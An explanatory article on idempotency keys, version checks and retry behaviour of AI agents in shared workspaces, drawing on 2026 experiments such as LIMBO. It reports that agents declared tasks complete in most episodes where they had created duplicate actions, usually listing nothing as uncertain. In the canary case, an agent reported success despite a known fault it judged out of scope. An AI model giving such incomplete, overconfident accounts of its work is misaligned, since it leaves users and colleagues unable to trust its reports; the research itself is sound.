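# Idempotence and look-before-you-write norms for AI agents in shared workspaces

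## What do idempotence, reading before writing and reconciliation mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run commands and send requests to other services. Much of this work takes place in shared workspaces, which are any stores of files, documents, records or running resources that more than one person or agent can change, such as a code repository, a wiki, a company's ticket system or a cloud account. An agent can do its own task well and still leave the workspace worse for everyone else, for example by opening a ticket that already exists, saving a file over a colleague's correction, or starting a test server and never stopping it.

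Idempotence, reading before writing and reconciliation come from distributed systems, the branch of computing that deals with programs on separate machines. Messages between these machines can get lost, and a program can work from an outdated copy of the data. An idempotent operation leaves the same state whether a client performs it once or many times. Reading before writing means checking the present state of a thing before changing it. A reconciliation loop repeatedly compares a system's actual state with its intended state and acts only on the difference. Engineers met these problems long before language models existed and designed the remedies for ordinary programs. A language model behaves differently enough from those programs to cause trouble.

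### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a harness, the software that runs the model's actions, keeps its context (the text the model works from) and handles errors. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is a harness and Claude is the model inside it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the coding agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

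The model's output may contain a tool call, a structured request to read or change something outside the context. The harness runs the call. It then adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model, as InfoQ (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces its next step from this longer prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final message for the user. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

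Whatever an agent reads stays in its context as it was at the moment of reading. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for coordinating agents that run at the same time, calls such a value a "fixed premise". If an agent reads x and gets v0, and somebody then changes x to v1, the agent keeps treating x as v0 until it reads x again or a message from outside corrects it. Until then, it relies on a stale read, which is information about something that has since changed.

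An agent's context can also lose information, because it has a maximum length and a long run can fill it. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for how business software should present its functions to agents, lists context truncation, timeouts and ambiguous results among the reasons a model may repeat a tool call. An agent may therefore lose the record of something it has already done while keeping a fact that is no longer true.

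### Idempotence

In mathematics a function f is idempotent if f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. Absolute value is an example, since taking it a second time changes nothing. In computing, x stands for the state of a system and f for an operation on it.

Suppose a website runs on several identical copies of a program, called replicas. If x is the current number of replicas, the command "set replicas to 3" is f(x) = 3, so f(f(x)) is still 3. The command "add one replica" is g(x) = x + 1, so g(g(x)) is x + 2. Repeating the first command does no harm, but if an agent repeats the second by mistake, the company pays for a replica it doesn't need.

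HTTP, the protocol behind the web and most online services, builds this distinction into its request types, called methods. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines a method as idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect on the server as one. PUT, which replaces the content at a known address, and DELETE are both idempotent. POST is not, because the server processes the content it receives by its own rules and often creates a new record with a new identifier, so two POSTs can create two records. IANA's official *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) also lists PATCH, which changes part of a resource, as non-idempotent.

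The distinction matters most when a connection breaks before the reply arrives, because the client cannot determine whether the server acted. It can safely resend a PUT. Fielding and colleagues specify that it should not automatically retry a POST unless it can determine that this particular request is safe to repeat or that the server never applied the first one. Services can make a POST safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognize repeated requests and carry out the operation only once.

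Idempotence is defined by the state a call leaves behind, so repeated calls can return different replies. MDN, a reference site for web developers, points out that the first DELETE will usually return 200 (success) and the next one 404 (not found). An agent that takes the 404 for a failure and starts looking for something else to delete has made a mistake, because the deletion already succeeded. MDN also warns that a server can put a non-idempotent operation behind a method that is supposed to be idempotent. The tool contract, meaning what a service guarantees about a call, is therefore a better guide than the method's name. It covers whether a client may repeat the call, whether it can read the effect back, and how soon.

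Idempotence also doesn't protect changes that others make between an operation and its retry. In the formula f(f(x)), nothing happens between the two applications of f, but in a shared workspace something may. Suppose an agent sets the number of replicas to 3 and gets no reply. A colleague sees traffic rising and sets the number to 5. The agent then retries and sets it back to 3, undoing the colleague's change even though the agent's operation is idempotent.

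### Blind writes, state-dependent writes and the lost update

Lyu and colleagues sort writes into two classes. A blind write sets a value regardless of what was there before, as when an agent overwrites a configuration setting or deletes an entry. The result of a state-dependent write, which they call a "read-modify-write", depends on what was there, as when an agent appends a line to a list or creates an entry whose identifier the server assigns. Repeating a blind write is harmless if nobody else has changed the target in the meantime, but repeating a state-dependent write usually isn't. Some partial updates depend on the earlier state and can still be repeated safely, but Lyu and colleagues cautiously count those as state-dependent.

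Saving a file sits awkwardly across this border. To the storage system it is a blind write, since new text replaces old text. But the agent composed the new text from a copy that it read some time ago, and the result is only right if that copy is still current. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing that many failures of multi-agent systems are problems of simultaneous access, give the example of two agents at work on one file of helper functions, `utils.py`. Agent A is making one function faster while agent B fixes a bug in another. In four steps it can go like this:

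1. A reads `utils.py`, version 1.
2. B reads `utils.py`, version 1.
3. B saves version 1 plus the bug fix.
4. A saves version 1 plus the faster function.

The file now has the faster function, and the bug is back. This is a lost update, in which someone working from an older copy overwrites another change. The two edits were to different functions, and both saves succeeded without an error message. The result would be the same whether A and B were agents, people or one of each. A version check, which makes a write fail if the target has changed since the writer read it, would have stopped A at the fourth step.

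A stale read can cause damage even when no agent overwrites another's work. In another example from Yang and colleagues, agent A reads `utils.py` and then writes a separate file, `main.py`, that uses a function called `f_A`. While A is working, agent B renames that function to `func_A`. Each file contains what its editor intended, but the import in `main.py` fails because `f_A` no longer exists.

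### Reading before writing, and reconciliation

Reading before writing means that an agent searches for an existing thing before creating a new one, and reads a thing's current content before changing it. Each check takes about one tool call. How much protection it gives depends on how recent and how thorough it was. For example, checking the office fridge before going to the shop can prevent someone from buying milk the office doesn't need. But if two colleagues both check at nine, see that the milk has run out, and go shopping at noon, they will bring back twice as much as the office needs.

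Suppose the errand "buy two cartons" is replaced by a note on the fridge door that reads "there should be two cartons in here". Whoever passes counts the cartons and buys what is missing. Running the errand twice produces four cartons, while acting on the note twice, one visit after the other, produces two. The note is a desired state, which describes how things should be rather than the steps to take, and the counting and buying make up a reconciliation loop. Kubernetes and Terraform, two widely used tools for running cloud systems, manage servers in roughly this way. Every round starts from a fresh count, so nobody has to remember what they bought last time, which suits an agent, given how its memory works. The weakness is that counting doesn't show whether a difference is accidental or deliberate. If a colleague brings a third carton for a party, someone who follows the note to the letter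 will take it away. Engineers use the word drift for such differences, which come from changes that people or programs make outside the loop.

### Duplication, clutter and conflicting edits

Agents that neglect these precautions cause three kinds of harm: duplication, clutter and conflicting edits. Duplication occurs when an action that should happen once is actually carried out again. In the example from *Agent-First Tool API*, an agent retries creating a ticket and the system ends up with two. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), an experiment on agents whose requests fail, defines duplication to include extra actions that are later reversed. A customer who gets a refund for a double charge still had money taken twice. Clutter consists of files, branches, records, processes or resources that an agent leaves behind and nobody needs, such as a scratch script or a forgotten test server.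 Conflicting edits include the lost update and the broken import described above. One harm can turn into another. If an agent writes a second copy of a helper function, the duplication becomes a conflict when somebody fixes a bug in only one of the copies.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at 12 agent frameworks and found reports of problems with the side effects of tool calls in every one. The reports include CrewAI sending emails twice, retries in n8n causing repeated charges, and Cursor reverting the work of unrelated agents when one agent's work was undone. These reports come largely from issue trackers, forums and documentation, so they are good evidence that the problem is widespread among tools, but of little use for estimating how often it happens in any one of them.

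These harms are quiet, partly because each instance is small. One surplus ticket takes a minute to close. The task also tends to look finished. In Li's experiment, which ran agents against simulated services with deliberately injected faults, an agent that had carried out some action twice still declared its task complete 90% of the time. (The figure describes what agents report once a duplicate exists. It is not the rate of duplicates.)

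Lyu and colleagues observed a subtler case on a live cluster of servers. One agent had to repair every service that was running a faulty software version. Another had to prepare a canary for one of those services, a trial copy that would later take a small share of real traffic. The second agent read the service's version number less than four seconds before the first agent repaired it, and built the canary on the faulty version. The first agent had listed the services to repair before the canary existed, so it did not repair the canary. Both agents reported success. The first agent found the canary in its closing check but judged it to be outside its assignment, which was true in a narrow sense. The fault would not show until the canary received traffic.

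These mistakes usually affect someone other than the person who gave the agent its task. That person sees a completed task, while a colleague finds out the following week that a bug fix has vanished, or whoever pays the cloud bill wonders about an unfamiliar server. Researchers have overlooked similar problems. Li notes that earlier studies of how agents recover from failed tool calls scored them on whether they completed the task, so a duplicate did not lower their scores.

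### How an agent differs from an ordinary client program

An ordinary program can read a record and write back an update within milliseconds. An agent has to run a model between the read and the write. Yang and colleagues put a model's inference, the computation that produces its output, at seconds to minutes, against milliseconds for the tool calls themselves. If other people change a file once an hour on average, at random moments, the chance of at least one change during a gap of t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/60). That is about three in a million for a gap of ten milliseconds and 8% for five minutes. The hourly rate is invented, but at any plausible rate the risk of a change during the gap is thousands of times higher for the agent.

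People are slow too, and they overwrite each other's documents for the same reason. But agents also read very broadly. Lyu and colleagues observe that they search whole repositories and list every resource in a system, and anything they read can go stale. If an agent has read twenty files and each changes independently once an hour on average, the chance that at least one changes within five minutes is about 81%. Most such changes are irrelevant, such as when another agent adds a line to a log file that the first agent only scanned. This makes the problem harder to handle with a rule. Discarding an agent's work whenever anything it has read changes would waste a lot of good work, but if agents ignored all changes, they would miss the relevant ones.

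Agents also differ from conventional programs in how they word repeated requests. A conventional program that retries a request normally sends the same one again, and the usual protections against duplicates depend on that. An agent may rewrite the request and word it slightly differently. Zheng and colleagues note that this happens even with the model's randomness setting at zero, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which words the model produces. If the agent also makes up a new reference number, the receiving service cannot detect the repeat and carries out the request again. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with agents that a framework had reset to an earlier saved point, which erased the first attempt from their context. Their result applies less directly to an agent that retries within the same run, because it can still see its first request and copy it.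 Differences in wording can also cause problems when an agent checks for earlier work before writing. An agent that filed a ticket under "Login page returns error 500" and later searches for "users cannot sign in" may not find its own ticket and so open another.

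## Why do retries create duplicates, and what prevents them?

Suppose an agent asks a ticket system to create a ticket and gets a timeout thirty seconds later. The request may never have reached the server, the server may have created the ticket but its reply got lost, or the request may still be in a queue and the ticket will appear in a minute. The agent sees the same timeout in all three cases.

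*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) considers an agent that has tried to pay an invoice and received no confirmation. Anything the agent does next can be wrong. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment went through, the invoice may stay unpaid. If it asks for a refund as a precaution, the refund may be for a payment that never happened. If it waits, the matter stays open. Databases have recovery protocols that eventually settle such doubts, but outside services usually don't, so the doubt lasts until the service offers a way to resolve it.

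### Where retries come from

The model can retry a call, and so can the software beneath it, which includes the library that sends HTTP requests, the harness and sometimes a workflow engine that records each step of a long job so the job can resume after a crash. These lower layers may repeat a call without leaving a trace in the model's context. Retries also multiply across layers, so if the library, the harness and the model each make up to three attempts, one intended action can lead to 27 requests.

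Selecting "at-most-once" execution may not be enough to prevent duplicates. In a workflow engine from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, an interrupted step runs again by default when the job resumes. According to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, developers can select at-most-once execution instead, which makes the engine report the interruption without rerunning the step. But this covers only a single attempt. If the step also has a retry policy, the policy can start a new attempt, which could charge a customer's card a second time. To prevent that, a developer has to select at-most-once execution and also turn retries off.

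### What agents do after a fault

The best evidence on how agents handle such failures comes from LIMBO, a simulated environment that Li built and tested in September 2026. Its six services are social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents use them for ordinary office tasks, such as announcing a release on two platforms, opening a ticket about it and emailing a summary. The environment injects a fault at one chosen write, and a grading program then compares the task with a ledger of everything the services executed. The tests covered nine models and 25,930 episodes. All the models ran in a minimal harness, and some also ran in three production harnesses: Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Hermes.

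There are twelve kinds of fault. Four are timeouts that look identical to the agent: the service never acts, it acts but the reply gets lost, it acts 90 seconds after the request, or it acts after a random delay of between 40 seconds and two hours. Two are server errors (HTTP 500), one returned when the request failed and the other when it succeeded. One fault stops a batch of database rows halfway. Another is redelivery, in which the network delivers one request twice and the agent sees only a normal success message. The remaining four are plain errors, such as an outage, where nothing has happened and the response makes this clear.

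When a service completed an action but its reply was lost, the six strongest models created duplicates in only 0.5% of episodes. They typically checked the service's records, found that the action had gone through and didn't repeat it. Two weaker models, mai-code-1.1-flash and gpt-5.4-mini, repeated the action in 18% of these episodes. When the service instead returned an HTTP 500 after completing the action, the duplicate rate was 8% for the strong models and 47% for the weak ones, perhaps because a server error suggests failure more strongly than a timeout does.

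Duplicates were far more common with late commits, where the request takes effect after the agent has stopped waiting for it. The six strong models duplicated the action in 56% of these episodes, with rates from 25% for gpt-6-astra to 72% for grok-4.7. Under redelivery the rate was 74% and varied little between models, since an agent that receives a success message has no reason to check. Only an idempotency key on the original request could have prevented those duplicates, and two of the eleven non-idempotent kinds of write in LIMBO accepted one.

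Li also estimated how much of the explainable variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the tool contract. For faults that an immediate check can resolve, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For late commits and redelivery, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. A better model therefore helps a lot with lost replies but very little with delayed requests.

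Every task also ended with a reminder to perform each action exactly once. Removing the reminder for six models raised the duplicate rate from 12% to 22% on faults that a check can resolve, from 58% to 71% on late commits, and only from 74% to 75% on redelivery. The weaker models depended most on the reminder. Without it, their rate on the resolvable faults rose from 29% to 51%, while the stronger models' rate rose from 4% to 7%. Few people end their requests with such a sentence, so the higher figures are probably closer to everyday use. All of these rates cover only episodes in which a fault occurred. Agents created no duplicates in the other episodes, so the 56% figure is not the share of all an agent's tickets that are duplicates.

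The choice of harness made almost no difference. Duplicate rates were 26% in the minimal harness, 27% in Copilot CLI, 29% in Hermes and 30% in Codex CLI. All four had the same tools and a common preamble, which may have hidden some differences. But when Li added a layer beneath the model that automatically resent failed calls up to three times, as many client libraries do, the share of episodes in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The layer turned every lost reply into a duplicate before any error reached the model.

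Users would rarely have learned about a duplicate from the agent. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate. In 80% of those episodes, they also listed no operation as uncertain, although the final report had a field for uncertain operations.

### Why checking first is not always enough

A late commit can create a duplicate even when an agent checks before retrying, and Li proves that checking cannot rule this out. The example below explains the argument using the ticket from the beginning, with an agent that looks for the ticket before asking again.

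| Time | What the agent does | If the request got lost | If the request is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Asks for a ticket | The request never arrives | The request waits in a queue |
| 10:00:30 | Gets a timeout | No ticket exists | No ticket exists |
| 10:00:40 | Lists recent tickets | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| 10:00:45 | Asks again | The server creates OPS-101 | The server creates OPS-101 |
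| 10:02:00 | Has moved on | One ticket exists | The old request creates OPS-102 |

Until 10:00:45 the agent sees the same things whether its request is late or lost, so it has to act the same way in both cases. If it retries, it creates a duplicate when the request was only late, and if it doesn't, the ticket is never created when the request was lost. More intelligence doesn't help, because nothing the agent can read shows which case it is in.

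An agent is certain to create a duplicate if its write isn't idempotent and accepts no key, and δ > T + λ. Here T is the time after the timeout within which the agent always completes the task if the original request never executes, λ is the lag before a new record shows up in a search, and δ is the time from the timeout until a late request takes effect. In the table, T is 15 seconds, λ is zero and δ is 90 seconds. An agent that waited ten minutes before checking would avoid this duplicate, but not one from a request that was eleven minutes late.

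The proof leaves an agent two options. It can give up the certainty of finishing and ask a person, or it can wait if it knows the longest a request can be delayed.

Asking a person worked well in LIMBO, where a simulated operator could inspect what had happened. Among the 84 late-commit episodes in which the agent never repeated the write, 1% had duplicates. Agents mostly asked when they couldn't check for themselves. Faulty episodes produced duplicates 13% of the time when agents couldn't look up the result of a write, 28% when they could look it up immediately, and 31% when it appeared after a lag. Being able to look gave agents false confidence. However, the simulated operator always answered truthfully when available, and a busy colleague might not.

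Waiting before a retry can fail to prevent a duplicate if the wait is too short. In 123 late-commit episodes, an agent waited at least a minute before repeating the write, and all of them ended with a duplicate. Nearly all involved services with a search lag. The agents waited out the documented lag starting from the error, but the lag starts only when the late request takes effect, and the agents didn't know when that would be. If an email goes out 90 seconds after the request and takes another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder, a search three minutes after the request still won't find it.

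Li then built the waiting into the software around the model, with a fixed assumption about how late a request could be. When every late request took effect after 90 seconds, assuming a maximum of two minutes gave exactly-once results in 99% of episodes. Episodes averaged 3.8 simulated minutes, compared with 2.9 without the added wait, which is a worthwhile tradeoff. The tradeoff was poor when delays were random and could last up to two hours. A five-minute assumption gave exactly-once results in 67% of episodes, and a one-hour assumption raised that to 84% but stretched the average episode to 50 minutes. Idempotency keys, with software to attach them, gave 94% in a minute and a half.

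### How an idempotency key works

A key removes the need to find out what happened. The company monday.com, which sells work-management software, documents a typical version in *Idempotency*:

1. Before the first attempt, the client generates a unique string, such as a long random identifier, and stores it alongside the request.
2. The client sends the request with this key in a header called `Idempotency-Key`.
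3. The service carries out the request, stores the successful response for 30 minutes and returns it.
4. If the response gets lost, the client sends the same request with the same key. The service returns the stored response without acting again, and a header marks it as a replay.
5. If the original is still running when the repeat arrives, the service returns error 409 (conflict) and a waiting time, after which the client tries again with the same key.

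In the ticket example, a key prevents the late request from creating a duplicate. The server creates OPS-101 in response to the repeat at 10:00:45 and records the key. When the original request arrives at 10:02:00 with the same key, the server finds the record and doesn't create another ticket.

Li's other proposition is that this is sufficient. Suppose a service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats and continues an interrupted batch from where it stopped. Then a client that keeps resending with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement gets exactly one effect, because resending ensures that the request takes effect and the shared key prevents it from doing so more than once. This holds whether the original request was lost, succeeded, arrived late, stopped halfway or arrived twice.

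Li tested this by changing LIMBO so that every non-idempotent write accepted a key. Agents attached keys in 98% of the faulty episodes without any new instruction. The table gives the share of episodes with duplicates for four models. The last column shows results with a "guard", a small program between the model and its tools that attaches missing keys and checks before retries.

| Fault | Few writes accept keys | All writes accept keys | All accept keys, with guard |
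|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| HTTP 500 hiding a success | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% | 7% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The duplicates that remained under late commits came from writes that agents repeated without a key from the first attempt. In 56 repeats, the first attempt had carried no key, and 68% of these created a duplicate. In two others, the agent made up a new key. None of the 432 repeats that reused the original key created a duplicate.

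*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry as justified only if the service guarantees that repeating the request with the same key has no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the original attempt ended without an effect and can't take effect later. A search that finds nothing meets neither condition. Under this rule, a retry can still be a mistake even if it turns out well.

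Preventing duplicates also doesn't establish whether an action took effect. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed a system at chosen moments while it carried out tool calls that models had proposed earlier. The full setup used keys, a ledger of actions, and a check of the target's records after the crash. It produced no repeated effects in 200 cases, while three simpler setups produced 117 each. When Xu removed only the check, there were still no duplicates, but the system couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 crashes that came just after an action had taken effect, so a person would have had to look into each one. The full setup handled about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one, though the difference might not be noticeable for most agents because they spend so much time waiting for a model.

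### How keys fail

The guarantee holds only if the service has stored the first response. Under the rules in *Idempotency*, the service runs a request with the same key afresh after 30 minutes, so an agent that waits an hour for a human's answer and then retries has no protection. The service also doesn't store responses larger than one megabyte, or any response once a user has exceeded a storage budget. An error response frees the key, so if the service sent an HTTP 500 after completing the work, a retry would repeat it.

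A less obvious cause of duplicates is recording the action and the idempotency key separately. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that saves an event in one database transaction and marks the key as used in another. If the database saves the event but the confirmation is lost, the system treats the attempt as failed and releases the key. A retry then records the same call again. This conclusion comes from reading the code. The triggering crash did occur once, but no test run produced the duplicate. Saving the event and marking the key in a single transaction prevents this duplication.

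The most common advice for clients is to use the same key for every attempt, but it's easy to break this rule. In one LIMBO episode, an agent added "-retry1" to its key, which defeats the mechanism even though it looks like tidy record-keeping. A program makes the same mistake if it generates a random key inside the code that retries, because every attempt then gets a new key. In the AWS workflow engine, a key that the program generates outside a recorded step changes whenever the job replays, so AWS tells developers to generate the key inside a recorded step.

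Alternatively, the program can calculate the key from the request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends applying a hash function, which turns any text into a short string, to the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body. The same request then always gives the same key, even if the program has no record of the first attempt. The document also recommends checking for a stored result before acting, and passing the key, or one derived from it, to any agent that takes over part of the work.

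Comparing request fingerprints works well for ordinary programs, but agents may reword a request when they repeat it. If an agent first files "Login page returns error 500" and then "Login page is returning a 500 error", the fingerprints don't match, and the service creates two tickets.

Hashing fewer fields helps with this. In *Agent-First Tool API*, each tool specifies the input fields that make up its key, and the service treats a repeat of that key within 24 hours as the same request. For an invoice, the customer and invoice number would be enough. Tickets are harder because often only the free text distinguishes one from another. If the key covers only the building and the category, the service will discard the second of two genuine plumbing complaints from one building on the same day, which is probably worse for the tenant than a duplicate ticket.

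Some designs add the time to the fingerprint so that people can deliberately repeat an action later. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate a key from the agent's identifier, the action type, the payload and a "timestamp bucket", the interval containing the current time. With hourly buckets, an attempt at 10:59:50 and a retry at 11:00:20 get different keys, so the action happens twice. Two intended payments of the same amount to the same person at 10:05 and 10:40 get the same key, so only one goes through.

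No bucket length can keep every retry in the same bucket as the first attempt and also keep genuine repeats apart. If a retry comes g minutes after the first attempt and buckets last B minutes, with g smaller than B, the chance that the two land in different buckets is g/B. For a retry after 30 seconds, that is 10% with five-minute buckets and 0.8% with hourly ones, but hourly buckets merge far more genuine repeats. A wrapper that calculates the key once and reuses it avoids this problem for its own retries, but not when the model calls the tool again and the wrapper calculates a new key. Including the agent's identifier in the key can also let duplicates through, because a second agent that takes over the task will have a different identifier.

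An agent can also choose the wrong key when it has been given the right one. Liu and colleagues told models about a timeout and gave them the original key and the service's rules, and in some prompts added a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the invalid one was labeled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two related models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made no mistakes under either label. The tests show that a stray identifier from a log can mislead a model, but they covered four artificial tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so they provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

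Most of these failures disappear if the harness controls the key instead of the model. Li recommends that the harness generate one key for each intended action, store it outside the model's context and attach it to every attempt, replacing any key the model supplies. It is still hard to determine whether a new call is a retry or a new intended action. With a reworded ticket, the harness has to make the same distinction that the hash function failed to make correctly.

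### Software that checks before it retries

If a service doesn't accept keys, software around the model can still enforce a check. In the wrapper that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues built, each tool comes with a verifier, a read-only test of whether the intended result now exists. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper pauses and runs the verifier. It reports success if the result exists, repeats the call with the same key if the result is missing, and doesn't repeat the call if the test is inconclusive. Someone has to write a verifier for each kind of action, and it has to check the content as well, because an invoice may exist with its amount missing.

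The experiment used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on a task that involved activating a customer's account and sending a welcome message, and from 76% to 20% on one that involved recording an invoice. Success on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%. However, the comparison agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the experiment measures the gain over a deliberately careless agent. In a separate run, a version that checked but never retried produced duplicates in about 20% of cases, against 28% for the full wrapper. The difference may well be noise, but it fits the idea that the check prevents most of the duplicates.

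Li tested a wrapper of the same kind and found almost no gain for strong models, which were already checking before they retried. Exactly-once success stayed at 77% for claude-opus-5.5 and went from 79% to 78% for gpt-6-sol, while the weaker mai-code-1.1-flash rose from 59% to 62%. The more elaborate guard did some harm where services lacked keys. Models were told that the guard would verify before any repeat, and gpt-6-sol relied on this, asking the operator for help in only 3% of late-commit episodes, down from 12%. The guard couldn't see the late request either, and the model's duplicates in those episodes rose from 50% to 71%.

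Two other projects from 2026 reach compatible conclusions. Sun's *Did It Happen?* gave five models pairs of identical timeouts in software-engineering tasks, where the action had completed in only one of each pair. According to Li's summary, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they could query the status or use a stable key. The study left out delayed visibility and half-completed work, the cases in which a status query is least reliable. IdempotencyBench, by Gopnal Swamy, runs scripted agents under several retry schemes and finds that keys protect against duplicates only when they stay the same across attempts. Scripted agents can demonstrate this mechanism cleanly but can't show how often a real model would change its key. In LIMBO's late-commit episodes, real models changed the key only twice and reused the original 432 times.

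### What the Model Context Protocol tells an agent about retries

Whether a retry is safe depends on the tool. To help agents tell, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has let servers attach yes-or-no hints to each tool since March 2025. The hints include `readOnlyHint`, which means that the tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint`, which means that its changes may destroy something that exists rather than only add to it. `idempotentHint` means that a client can safely call the tool again with the same arguments. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), a client should assume that a tool without hints can change things, possibly destructively, and isn't safe to repeat.

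Clients can use the hints to skip confirmation for a read-only tool, warn users before running a destructive one, or retry an idempotent one after a failure. But nothing enforces the hints. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so the specification requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers wondered how a client could use information it can't rely on. The compromise was to call everything a hint and let each client decide how much to rely on it.

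Even an accurate `idempotentHint` covers little of what an agent needs after a timeout. Trofimov and Novikov point out that it supplies no idempotency key, and that no hint specifies how a client can look up the outcome of a call. A tool can accept a key as an input, but the agent has to learn separately for each tool whether it does. The hint also covers only repeats with the "same arguments", which excludes a request that the model has reworded. And an idempotent repeat can still undo someone else's work, as when a colleague changes the replica setting between two attempts.

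Many servers don't provide the hints. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the descriptions of 98,291 tools from the official MCP registry. About 74% had at least one hint, but a single publisher with a uniform template accounted for 45% of all the tools. Without that publisher, the figure was 53%. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. All the servers in that sample had hints on all of their tools or on none, so whether a tool has hints depends more on the developer's general habits than on a judgment about that tool.

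Clients also differ in whether they use the hints. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), a survey of source code from November 2026, lists Codex CLI among the programs that use them for confirmations, and LangChain's MCP adapters and the mcp-use library among those that don't. It also has a category for tools that ask the user to confirm a destructive action but go ahead if the client can't display the question.

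The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from July 28, 2026, and the next is planned for March 30, 2027. The July version made the core of the protocol stateless, so "any request can land on any instance" of a server, according to the protocol's announcement. A retry may therefore reach a different copy of the server from the original request. If the record of used idempotency keys is only in the first copy's memory, the second copy won't recognize the retry, so the record has to be in storage that all copies share.

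The July version also supports long-running work through an extension called Tasks. In the experimental version from November 2025, a server returned an identifier that the client could use to check whether the work had finished. This would resolve the uncertainty after many timeouts, but Trofimov and Novikov note that the message carrying the identifier can also be lost, which leaves the client with the same problem one step earlier. Li argues for three additions to protocols like MCP: a standard parameter for idempotency keys, a declared way to look up the result of every write, and documented limits on how late a request can take effect and how long its result can stay invisible. Judging by their titles, the five proposals for new annotations that Model Context Protocol listed in March 2026 concerned other matters, mainly trust, secrets and unsafe output.

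## Does reading a file first protect changes made by others?

Reading a file first protects other people's work only if nobody changes the file between the read and the write. For an agent, this gap includes at least one run of the model, and sometimes a pause while the user approves the edit. If others change a file once an hour on average, a five-minute gap gives an 8% chance of missing a change, and rereading the file ten seconds before saving lowers that to about 0.3%. The reread takes only one extra tool call, but over a thousand saves it still leaves about three overwritten changes. To close the gap completely, the storage system has to check the file's version at the moment of the write.

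### How a version check works

HTTP has a standard way to do this. When a server returns a page or record, it can attach an ETag, a short label for that version of the content. A client that wants to change the content sends the label back in a header called `If-Match`, and the server makes the change only if the label is still current. Suppose an agent is adding a name to a team's emergency contacts on a wiki while a colleague corrects a phone number on the same page:

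1. The agent requests the page. The server returns the text with `ETag: "v7"`.
2. The colleague saves the corrected number, and the server labels the new version "v8".
3. The agent sends its new text in a PUT request with `If-Match: "v7"`.
4. The server finds that the current version is "v8", changes nothing and returns error 412 (precondition failed).
5. The agent requests the page again and gets the corrected number. It adds the name to this text and sends it with `If-Match: "v8"`. The server saves it as "v9".

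Without the header in step 3, the server would have restored the wrong phone number and reported success. Clients can leave the header out, but a server can require it by returning error 428 (precondition required) when it is missing. A related header, `If-None-Match: *`, makes a PUT succeed only if nothing exists at the address, which prevents an agent from overwriting an existing page when it means to create a new one.

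A version check also prevents an idempotent retry from undoing a colleague's work. In the replica example, the server would have rejected the retry if the agent had sent the label of the version it originally read. But a 412 after a timeout is ambiguous. Somebody else may have changed the setting, or the agent's own first request may have succeeded and changed the label. The HTTP standard by Fielding and colleagues allows a server to report success if it can tell that it has already applied the change, but doesn't require this. The agent therefore has to read the setting to find out what happened.

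Processors apply the same principle to memory in an instruction called compare-and-swap. A program supplies a memory location, the value it expects there and a new value. The processor writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one, and otherwise reports failure. It compares and writes in one indivisible step, so no other program can change the value in between. An agent that looks up the ETag, sees that it hasn't changed and then sends an ordinary PUT makes the same comparison, but someone else can change the file between the check and the PUT. Databases use version checks for whole groups of reads and writes, an approach called optimistic concurrency control.

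Compare-and-swap checks only the current value, so unlike a version counter, it doesn't detect when a value has changed from A to B and back to A. This rarely matters for documents. If a colleague adds a sentence and then deletes it, the agent's copy is correct again.

### The guard in coding tools

Files on disk don't have ETags, so coding tools have to build their own check. Claude Code's editing tool allows an edit only if the agent has read the file during the session, nobody has modified it since, and the text to be replaced is there.

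The tool refuses an edit if the agent hasn't read the file. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* lists nine such refusals in the logs of one project. For the second condition, the tool compares the time of the agent's last read with the file's modification time, which the operating system updates at every save. According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Claude Code makes this comparison twice. It first checks before asking the user for permission, so that nobody has to approve an edit based on an outdated file. It checks again after the user answers, because the user may take several minutes and the file could change in that time.

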